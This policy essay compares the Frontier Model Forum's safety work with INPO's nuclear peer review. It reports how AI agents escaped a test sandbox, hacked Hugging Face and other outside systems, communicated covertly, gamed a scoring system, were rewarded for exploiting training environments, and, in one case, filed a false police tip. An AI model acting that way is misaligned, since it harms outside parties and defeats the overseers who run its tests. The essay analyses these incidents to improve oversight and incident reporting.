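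But the Forum adds that its recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations", so a lab could answer almost any criticism by saying that the recommended practice did not suit it. The brief's advice on insider threats is about employees, but in July 2026 the threat came from OpenAI's own agents.

The Forum had published its first issue brief on agents, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the month before. It explained that choices about an agent's memory, its permission to use tools and its power to delegate work can limit a weakness or make it worse. It called the brief a preliminary overview and described security as a responsibility shared by developers, the businesses that deploy agents and the people who use them. That description is fair, but a reviewer would need to know which duties belonged to the lab.

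For testing models, the most detailed guide is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It describes three common methods:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model already considered safe to release, the developer can infer that it is probably safe too.
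- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as the laboratory skill that a novice would need to make a biological weapon.
- A threat simulation asks people to carry out a safe imitation of much of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measures the difference.

The first method takes days, and the second can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations are the most realistic but need so many resources that labs can't run one for every model. A reviewer could use these differences to ask whether a lab had chosen a strong enough method and given its testers enough time. However, the Forum accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions may be equally valid. A reviewer would therefore struggle to fault a lab for choosing the least demanding method, unless the lab's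 reasoning was plainly bad.

The members set different thresholds for whether a model passes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first when its capabilities could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The developer then decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to meet the second, which determines whether the developer can continue training or release the model.

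The companies measured risk from different starting points. In June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before considering safeguards. Meta asked whether a model allowed "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. If a rival had already released a model that helped weapon-makers just as much, Meta could reasonably conclude that its own model added nothing, while Anthropic would still count the help as a risk in its first assessment. A visiting engineer would have no agreed basis for calling either company wrong.

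Both approaches have drawbacks. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful company while its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. Measuring only the added risk permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which several models each make the world slightly more dangerous but none exceeds the risk limit. The Forum did not choose between the approaches, but suggested that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as those already in use elsewhere, provided that developers shared enough information about their safeguards. Peer reviewers could supply some of that information.

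The members' thresholds differ even within cyber risk, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) shows. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding new, valuable software flaws and automating attacks on them. It meets Meta's first threshold if it can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish on its own. A model could meet Amazon's threshold well before Meta's.

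The Forum found broad agreement that the models to worry about are those that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and those that can carry out whole attacks without people. But several frameworks refer to "significant" or "material" help, and the Forum acknowledged that the ambiguity of these terms could make it hard to compare companies. It thought an agreed definition might be useful. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also identified one core threshold but didn't settle what a company must do on reaching it.

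The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) comes much closer to a performance objective. The Forum says it is important for developers to verify that safeguards reduce risks to acceptable levels under realistic conditions. It suggests several kinds of evidence, including how often automated filters miss harmful requests, what outside attackers can get past them, and whether the safeguards still work after release. But it says only that developers "may" use these methods, and it does not set an acceptable miss rate.

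In the same report the Forum described sandboxing, running a model in an isolated environment with limited access to networks and files so that it can do little harm if other safeguards fail. About a year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment. The idea was familiar by then, but the Forum had set no test that the isolation had to pass. An INPO-style reviewer would want to know who last tried to break out of the sandbox and what the lab did about the result.

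The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) could help train such a reviewer. The Forum distinguishes between checking a developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and giving the developer extra expertise. An assessor checking the developer's tests might rerun those with results close to a threshold, or ask whether a hacking exercise measures hacking or just skill at puzzles. The Forum also warns assessors against reasoning errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

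The Forum's report acknowledges that documents show what a company intended to build and may reveal little about how the system works under stress. INPO addresses this by watching people work. The Forum instead advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. That is sensible if they are checking one claim about one model, but someone reviewing an organisation often can't know in advance what will matter. The Forum did not intend the report to guide reviews of organisations. It described members' current practices "rather than prescribed standards", which it said did not yet exist.

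### One passage rewritten as a standard

The best basis for an organisational standard is a short passage near the end of the report on capability assessments. The Frontier Model Forum observed there that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models. Developers "may choose" to also separate the assessors from the final decision-makers, who typically have the authority to stop training or deployment and are formally responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

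The following is an illustration of how that passage might look in INPO's format. Neither INPO nor the Forum has written or adopted it.

> The performance objective is that, for every frontier model, a named executive decides whether to continue training, allow internal use and release the model, basing each decision on a complete assessment by people with no stake in the launch. The objective has six criteria. First, a written record names the executive and a deputy who can act at any hour. Second, the assessors do not report to the manager responsible for the launch. Third, before testing, the assessors write down their methods and the results that would count against the model, and they record the reason for any later change. Fourth, the executive reads the assessors' own report, including any disagreements, before deciding. Fifth, the executive signs a statement of the remaining risk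 and the reasons for accepting it. Sixth, engineers working on the model know who can stop the work and have practised reaching that person.

A review team could ask for the records of the last three models, interview the assessors without their managers present, and call the deputy on a Sunday night. If the executive had seen only a summary written by the launch team, the lab would fail the fourth criterion, however well the model did in its tests.

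The Forum had already described much of this as what developers typically do or may do. The deputy, the unedited report and the practice calls are additions. The third criterion also requires methods to be written down in advance, which the Forum had left optional. The Forum had warned that this may sometimes be undesirable, because assessors often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. Letting them change the method if they record the reason would address most of that concern.

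The passage was easy to turn into a standard, but getting six companies to let a competitor's engineer mark them down for not meeting it would be much harder. Some might object to the second criterion because their reporting lines are different, or say that a small lab can't keep a deputy on call.

The Forum has good reason to be cautious about test methods. Benchmarks stop being informative as models improve, and a standard that required today's tests could soon be out of date. But the Forum could write criteria for how labs make decisions, such as whether an executive reads the full assessment, without waiting for agreement on how to measure biological or cyber risk.

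### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum has also helped pay for new tests. Its founding members and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, supported the $12 million AI Safety Fund, created in late 2023. According to the Forum's *Annual Report*, the first round awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biosafety evaluations, ways of dealing with dangerous capabilities, and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI. The November 2025 round of more than $5.2 million added work on cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The average grant rose from about $330,000 to more than $470,000.

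The best-known result is probably the Virology Capabilities Test. A team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote its 322 questions to test whether a model can give practical help when virus research goes wrong. Seeing why an experiment has failed takes experience, even though many people can look up how it is supposed to work. The questions include original photographs and microscope images, and experts have validated the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, developed about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Nemesys had not yet released them when the annual report came out because it was still reviewing whether they could help an attacker.

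Both tests are useful, and SecureBio has made its test available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. But the Forum does not appear to require its members to use either one. A company can decide whether to run a test, which version of a model to try and whether to publish the score. If it tests the model with all its safeguards on, a reassuring result may reveal little about what someone could do after bypassing them.

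The Forum could ask every member to run the virology test on each new frontier model under the same conditions and report the result. This would be cheaper than a site visit and would give reviewers a common measurement. Reviewers would still have to find out who saw a worrying score and whether it delayed anything.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The clearest case of rivals checking one another took place outside the Forum's programmes. In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and they published the results in parallel on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind and said it would help ensure that labs kept testing models against new and challenging scenarios.

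OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, as reported in Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so the testers could see more of the models' own behaviour. This gave the testers more access than ordinary customers get, but no access to unreleased models.

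Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, and for abilities that a model could use to undermine safety tests and human oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). OpenAI's tests of Claude were somewhat different and covered hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack it (Crouse, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, 2025). OpenAI said it was mainly interested in models' propensities for harmful action (ETCentric, *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, 2025).

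Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which showed some "concerning behavior", especially around misuse, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models like GPT-4.1.

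Anthropic praised a competitor's models, which is some evidence that rivals can judge each other fairly. But this is only one case, and both companies knew they were about to publish results on each other's models, which may have encouraged politeness.

The exercise also came too late to affect the models' release, because the public was already using all six. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on problems such as sycophancy. The tests took place in simulated settings, and each company chose its own tests, so the scores for the two sets of models are not directly comparable.

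Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was reviewing how the other isolated dangerous tests, trained its staff or decided what to release. If one of OpenAI's models helped too readily with misuse, Anthropic could report the behaviour but would not learn whether OpenAI's safety staff had already objected to it. An INPO team would want to know that, because a company that ignores its safety staff has a different problem from one whose staff didn't notice the behaviour.

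In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that labs test one another's models before release. This would fix the worst weakness of the 2025 exercise, because a bad result could still delay a launch. Labs would also have to show rivals their unreleased products, which neither company did in 2025. The proposal does not appear to have led to an agreement on which models the labs would test, how, or when.

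### Training and the people who run dangerous systems

INPO accredits training through a board with a majority of outsiders, but the Frontier Model Forum does not appear to offer any curriculum, qualification or accreditation for safety or security staff. In March 2026 its website menu listed two initiatives, the AI Safety Fund and information sharing. Judging by their titles, none of the 30 publications is a training standard. The core objectives on the Forum's home page do not include training staff.

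Participants in the Forum's biosafety working group presumably learn from it, but nobody has to pass a test or renew a qualification. The security brief recommends training employees on insider threats but does not specify what the course should contain, how often staff should take it or how a company would know that it had worked.

Qualifications for outside assessors have drawn slightly more interest. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that qualification and accreditation standards for third-party assessors were at an early stage, and SAFA's planners want to set qualifications for auditors. These requirements would apply to the people who inspect labs, whereas INPO accredits the training of the people who run the plants.

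Member firms may train their own staff well, but other companies cannot learn from a good programme or criticise a poor one unless the firm running it chooses to share it.

A reactor operator in the United States needs a personal licence from the NRC. In several jobs at AI labs, one person's mistake or hesitation could also cause serious harm outside the company, though no lab job is quite the same as a reactor operator's. The matches below are rough and unofficial.

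| Job at a lab | Nearest job at a nuclear plant | What the training might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty during a large training run | Reactor operator | Recognising unexpected behaviour; when and how to stop the run |
| Engineer testing dangerous capabilities, especially with safeguards switched off | Reactor operator carrying out an unusual test | Isolating the test; checking network access; containing an escape |
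| Analyst who reviews alerts about models or users | Control-room operator responding to alarms | Judging ambiguous alerts; whom to call and how soon |
| Administrator with access to model weights | Plant security staff | Two-person controls; spotting unusual requests |
| Executive who can halt training or release | Shift manager or plant manager | Understanding test results; deciding when evidence is incomplete |

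The case for a shared training programme is strongest for engineers who test dangerous capabilities. They have to make a model try hard to attack a target and ensure that it attacks nothing else. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have reached outside systems without permission during such tests. The course could use what both companies learned from those incidents.

Labs could also borrow the nuclear industry's use of simulators. The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations describes exercises in which one team attacks a company's safeguards while another defends and monitors them, including scenarios in which the model is the adversary. A visiting reviewer could watch the staff on duty during a staged escape by a model and see whether they notice it, know whom to call and feel able to stop an expensive run without asking permission.

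One objection to accreditation is that jobs at AI labs change too quickly. A nuclear plant keeps much of its equipment for decades, while an engineer at a lab may have new tools every few months, so INPO's six-year interval between renewals would be far too long, and a programme built around particular tools would soon be useless. But staff need some habits whatever tools they use, such as stopping when a result makes no sense or telling the next shift about a fault. INPO had to return to operator fundamentals about a decade after first dealing with them, so labs would probably need to keep teaching these habits.

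Accreditation would also matter less for AI than it does for nuclear power. A utility with accredited programmes satisfies the NRC's training requirements, so it has a practical reason to keep them accredited. AI developers do not appear to face a comparable federal rule. A lab that lost its accreditation could therefore keep operating with the same staff, unless its customers, insurers or fellow members objected.

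## Whether the Forum's information-sharing works like INPO's

Sharing information is the INPO function that the Forum comes closest to performing. Its six members have signed an agreement to share information, and they have set up and used a private channel. But the agreement mainly covers attacks on models and models' dangerous capabilities, while INPO's members also have to report their own mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other labs needed to know what had gone wrong in how OpenAI ran its tests, and it is doubtful that the agreement covers that.

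### What the members agreed to share

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. It had spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what companies could share and what legal protection they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All its members signed. They can share three kinds of information:

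- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A company might share who the attackers are or how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyber attacks or acting autonomously.

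Only member firms can receive this information, and each firm chooses whether to share anything. The Forum's director called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" when he testified before Congress in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The word "side" suggests that the agreement is separate from the terms of membership, so a company could perhaps stay in the Forum without signing it.

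The members have also limited how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. They include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and fixing gaps in the recipient's own systems. A lab that received a warning about test environments could therefore act on it.

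The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It does not appear to have published the agreement, or to have explained whether a company can report anonymously or withhold a report from a particular rival, or whether it would face a penalty for leaking one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* called the details of how the agreement is implemented and used "unclear". The Forum has published more since then, but not on these points.

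### What the Forum has reported since

On 16 February 2026 the Forum announced that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for biology or cybersecurity prompts that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

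The Forum gives no example of such an improvement in either document. It also does not say how many reports were shared, how many members sent one, or how quickly the others received them. INPO has published a count of reports while keeping the reports themselves within the industry, and the Forum could do the same without revealing any jailbreaks.

The only specific exchanges the Forum has described took place before the agreement or around the same time. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its models. Such notifications are useful, but they are little evidence of whether a company would tell its rivals something embarrassing, because both companies were willing to publish the material anyway.

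The Forum now wants to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In his testimony, Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, so the members' lawyers probably still have some doubts.

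### From a report to a checked repair

INPO's programme turns one plant's trouble into work at every other plant. The Forum's exchange performs some of the same steps.

| Step | INPO | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a report | Members must report events and near misses by set deadlines | Members choose whether and when to share; no published deadline |
| Screening | INPO's analysts judge how significant each event is and whether it applies elsewhere | Three categories limit what members share; it is not public whether anyone ranks the reports |
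| Analysis of cause | Analysts study serious events and look for patterns across plants | Not described |
| Recommended action | Event reports, with recommendations that members must address at the top two levels | Guidance and test datasets on some kinds of misuse; no published duty to use them |
| Check that members acted | Evaluation teams review each plant's response | Not described, and the Forum sends no teams |

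The Forum deliberately left out the trigger. In the May brief, it distinguishes continuous, voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government authority after an event that meets defined criteria. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum presented it at a NIST workshop. In the slides, also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum says it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

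INPO's system does not fit this division, because utilities must report to a non-governmental body. The Forum's brief has no category for a duty that competitors owe to one another, though it cites the nuclear industry as a source of useful lessons.

The Forum says in its brief that many near misses will fall below the threshold for a formal report to government but may still matter for safety, and that voluntary channels are generally better suited to them. This division of labour is reasonable if companies use the voluntary channel, but a near miss is easy to keep quiet because nobody outside the company has noticed any harm.

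The Forum also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, because a company may not yet know the cause. INPO's tentative records address this problem well.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much analysis the Forum does. Its staff may compare jailbreaks from different members and notice that they rely on the same weakness. The guidance on risky prompts suggests that somebody has combined information from several companies. But an organisation as small as the Forum probably can't investigate many complicated failures itself.

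The clearest gap between the Forum and INPO is in the final check. INPO sends people to see whether improvements have been made, while the Forum presumably learned of the "concrete" improvements from its members.

The Forum's exchange resembles the threat-sharing centres that banks, power companies and other industries use for cybersecurity more than INPO. Meserole described the Forum's channel as complementing those centres. Members of those centres mostly warn one another about outsiders, whereas a nuclear station reporting to INPO often has to admit that its own staff misread an alarm or skipped a step.

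### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, disclosed that an AI agent had got into its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was. The company had tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

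On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and they broke in to get the test's answers. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the company apparently did not know that its agents had hacked anyone outside until Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

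The public learned the scale of the breach from OpenAI's technical report on 26 August. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also reached a customer of Modal Labs and an account at another service.

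The same report revealed that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

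An INPO analyst would probably find that decision on 27 June more interesting than the software flaws. Engineers can patch a flaw once they know about it, but other labs also have on-call staff who must decide whether strange behaviour justifies stopping an expensive test. Those labs would want to know what the staff on 27 June had seen, what guidance they had and whether they knew about the observations in May.

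OpenAI also found a possible cause in its training. When the proper tools were missing or broken, agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment, and some received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and received credit. Other labs could check their own training for the same problem.

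### Who investigated

OpenAI led its own investigation, in contact with Hugging Face. By 29 July, OpenAI had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help verify what the models had done in the networks. It had also brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing from their post that was important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, wrote that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, communicated by unauthorised means. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then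 spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

The investigators did well to produce this in so little time, and it is closer to what INPO does after a serious event than anything the Forum has published. But OpenAI chose the investigators and defined the period of the incident. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, but the missed warnings came in May and June. They also tried to understand only the agents, whereas INPO would try to understand the managers and the staff on call as well.

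METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers could run the models involved and examine training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. It therefore does some of the collecting and sorting that INPO does for nuclear plants, though no lab has to report to it.

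### Whether the Forum played a part

The Forum played no visible part in the response. In its July statement and updates, OpenAI named Hugging Face, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood and its own Safety and Security Committee, and said it was notifying the software's vendor and the owners of other affected services. It did not mention the Forum or the other labs. As of 10 September, the Forum listed nothing about the breach among its publications and news, and its latest news item was still the February update on information sharing.

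This is only weak evidence that the Forum did nothing. Its exchange is confidential, so OpenAI could have briefed the other five members on the first day without any of them saying so publicly. INPO also sends its event reports to members rather than the public, so an outsider might see little of its work in the first weeks after an accident.

Anthropic's response is slightly better evidence. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during or around cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing its past evaluations after learning about OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. Apparently, either OpenAI did not share its May and June warnings through the Forum, or they were too vague or too easy to set aside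 to prompt this review.

It is also unclear whether the agreement covered what OpenAI had seen. The ability to break out of a test is plausibly a capability of concern, since the Forum's examples include cyber attacks and autonomy. A weakness in OpenAI's network is harder to classify, because the first category concerns flaws in models. The decision to let the test continue does not seem to belong in any of the three categories. A lawyer at OpenAI could reasonably have advised sharing information about the capability but not about the decision.

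Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by 24 July other AI executives were publicly calling on OpenAI to release more information. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to publish the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI promised a public report and published it about five weeks after its first announcement. In one respect this was better than an INPO report, because developers outside the Forum could read it too.

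### What an INPO-style notice could have changed

If the labs had been under INPO's reporting rules in 2026, and agents reaching the internet without permission had counted as urgent, OpenAI would have had six business days to send a tentative record of the May observations. That record would have been due in early June, about a month before the period that METR investigated. If OpenAI had reported only the 27 June alert, its record would have been due around 7 July, when that period began. Reporting the May observations would therefore have been much more valuable.

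Analysts could then have sent every lab a short notice, perhaps asking it to search past tests for agents that had reached outside systems, stop any test in which agents communicated in ways nobody had set up, and name the person responsible for stopping it. This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of anything INPO or the Forum has written.

The notice could not have prevented incidents that had already happened, and Anthropic could not have reported the first three of its four known incidents at the time, because it found them only by looking back. But if it had searched its records in June, it could have found any earlier incidents and told the affected organisations weeks sooner. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. At least three of the Forum's six members have therefore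 had this kind of accident.

Anthropic encouraged other labs to review their own tests. That is roughly what INPO would have recommended first in a notice, but the advice came from a competitor, after the damage, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the other labs followed it.

A notice might have helped OpenAI less, since it already had the information. OpenAI would have benefited more from having to send the report, because somebody outside the company would have read that agents were getting onto the internet and could have asked why the tests were still running. OpenAI's staff might still have given a confident answer. The agents also used a software flaw that nobody had known about, so OpenAI couldn't have learned from a notice to fix it, but it didn't need to know about the flaw to decide to stop the test.

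Information-sharing might also have helped between 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility. On 19 July OpenAI's agents began exploiting a flaw in a machine underneath their test environment, and eventually gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. A body that received Hugging Face's report could have asked every frontier lab on 16 July to check whether the agent was theirs, which might have helped OpenAI make the connection a few days sooner. But the Forum's exchange covers only its members, and Hugging Face is not one. Even the planned trial with outsiders will start with other frontier developers, not with the companies their agents might attack.

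Some later disclosures would have needed a different notice. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, while generating and performing practice tasks on random web pages. A warning about hacking tests would probably have missed this, because it did not happen in one. Labs also will not report an event if nobody knows whose agent caused it. The same timeline includes failed attempts by agents to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, the research lab that found them, did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, and it told the Canadian government only on 28 September.

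The number of reports could also become a problem. Agents may try something forbidden and fail many times in one evaluation, and a rule that covered every attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. Meserole has a point when he asks for "signal rather than volume". The labs could start with a narrow rule that requires a report whenever an agent under test reaches a system outside its permitted environment, even if it does no harm there. That rule would have covered OpenAI's observations in May.

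### Other proposals for reporting near misses

On 4 August members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which had grown to more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft is closer to INPO's system than the Forum's agreement is. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that it provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, joint analysis, and guidance that organisations can carry out and verify. Reviews would cover people and monitoring as well as models, so SAFE could examine a decision like the one on 27 June.

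The Linux Foundation, which announced the plan alongside Nvidia, said no widely adopted framework existed for confidentially sharing AI operational failures. The Forum's agreement was then more than a year old. The foundation may have considered the agreement too small to count or thought it did not cover operational failures.

SAFE is still a proposal, however, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not in the alliance when it began. Microsoft joined the alliance and could connect it with the Forum. For now, the labs whose agents escaped belong to the Forum, although SAFE better describes what they should report.

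Government reporting does not fill the gap either. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons among developers. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

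GovAI wants governments to include near misses and incidents during testing in their reporting systems, require developers to plan repairs, and check whether developers carry them out. This would add the steps missing from the Forum's exchange, but under government authority.

One objection is that companies will hide problems if reporting them leads to punishment. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) cites Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, as saying that policy should aim above all at rapid disclosure and joint repair. The Forum makes a similar argument for keeping its information-sharing voluntary. The worry is sensible, but it is mainly about what governments and courts might do with a report, so it is a weaker reason for the Forum's members not to require reports from one another.

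## What would make review findings binding on member labs

INPO cannot fine a utility, revoke its licence or shut down its plant, but a utility that ignores INPO's findings risks trouble with other utilities' chief executives, its insurer and the NRC. AI labs would need to face similar pressure before a review could bind them. But the labs compete for the same customers, so American antitrust law limits their ability to punish one another.

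### What a utility risks by ignoring INPO

INPO shares its plant ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives how each company's plants had scored. An executive with a bad grade had to face peers who had done better. They had good reason to press him to improve, because another serious accident could have closed their plants too.

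The utilities also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company they own. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of onsite property insurance at each reactor site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the site after an accident. Only NEIL currently provides this cover. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities.

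By 1984 NEIL was asking for INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of insurance. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, reported in 2011 that INPO's ratings also affected premiums. A higher premium is probably a minor annoyance for a company with a billion-dollar plant. Losing the cover would be far worse, because the company would have to find equivalent cover or explain to the NRC why it no longer met the rule.

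The NRC inspects the same plants as INPO under its own rules and can order a plant to shut down, though it does not enforce INPO's recommendations. A utility that does not fix a problem INPO found may later have to discuss it with the NRC.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Pate was defending INPO's record as well as criticising the company, but he attached many of the original documents.

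INPO found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive and chief operating officer about them at the exit meeting. Its team reported that managers were unwilling to confront or correct staff. INPO scheduled the next evaluation early, for December 1985, and gave the station a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter about it.

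In March 1986 the operators mishandled control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. Pate met the two executives privately to complain that the company had not trained its operators on similar events at other plants. In June the NRC imposed a $200,000 civil penalty after several operator errors that it thought showed inattention and complacency. INPO returned in October, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

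Late that year Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told management what they were seeing, and when that failed they told the NRC. The NRC checked the information it received, according to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988). On 31 March 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

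INPO's visiting evaluators had recognized the plant's weak supervision for more than two years, but INPO had not made the managers change. Outsiders who worked every shift saw the sleeping that weak supervision allowed, but INPO apparently did not know about it. This is a good argument for combining peer review with the kind of embedded evaluators that Anthropic has accepted.

The shutdown gave INPO much more leverage. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on recovery. A board committee then asked Pate for a briefing. On 28 August he told its members that the company's plan might satisfy the NRC but would not last, because head office had not changed. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether INPO realised that the company had just reorganised.

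By December INPO had heard that misconduct before the shutdown was worse than management had admitted. It asked to see the company's internal investigation, but the company refused. Pate phoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The company then handed over a stack of paper about seven inches thick. Witnesses described operators playing video games, rubber-band fights, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

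Pate's January letter called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed head office for it. INPO had previously taken its concerns to the company's executives. Pate now supplied a copy of the letter for every director, who together could replace those executives. He also asked the company to give copies to the plant's co-owners, the insurer NEIL and senior managers at the NRC, which could keep the plant closed.

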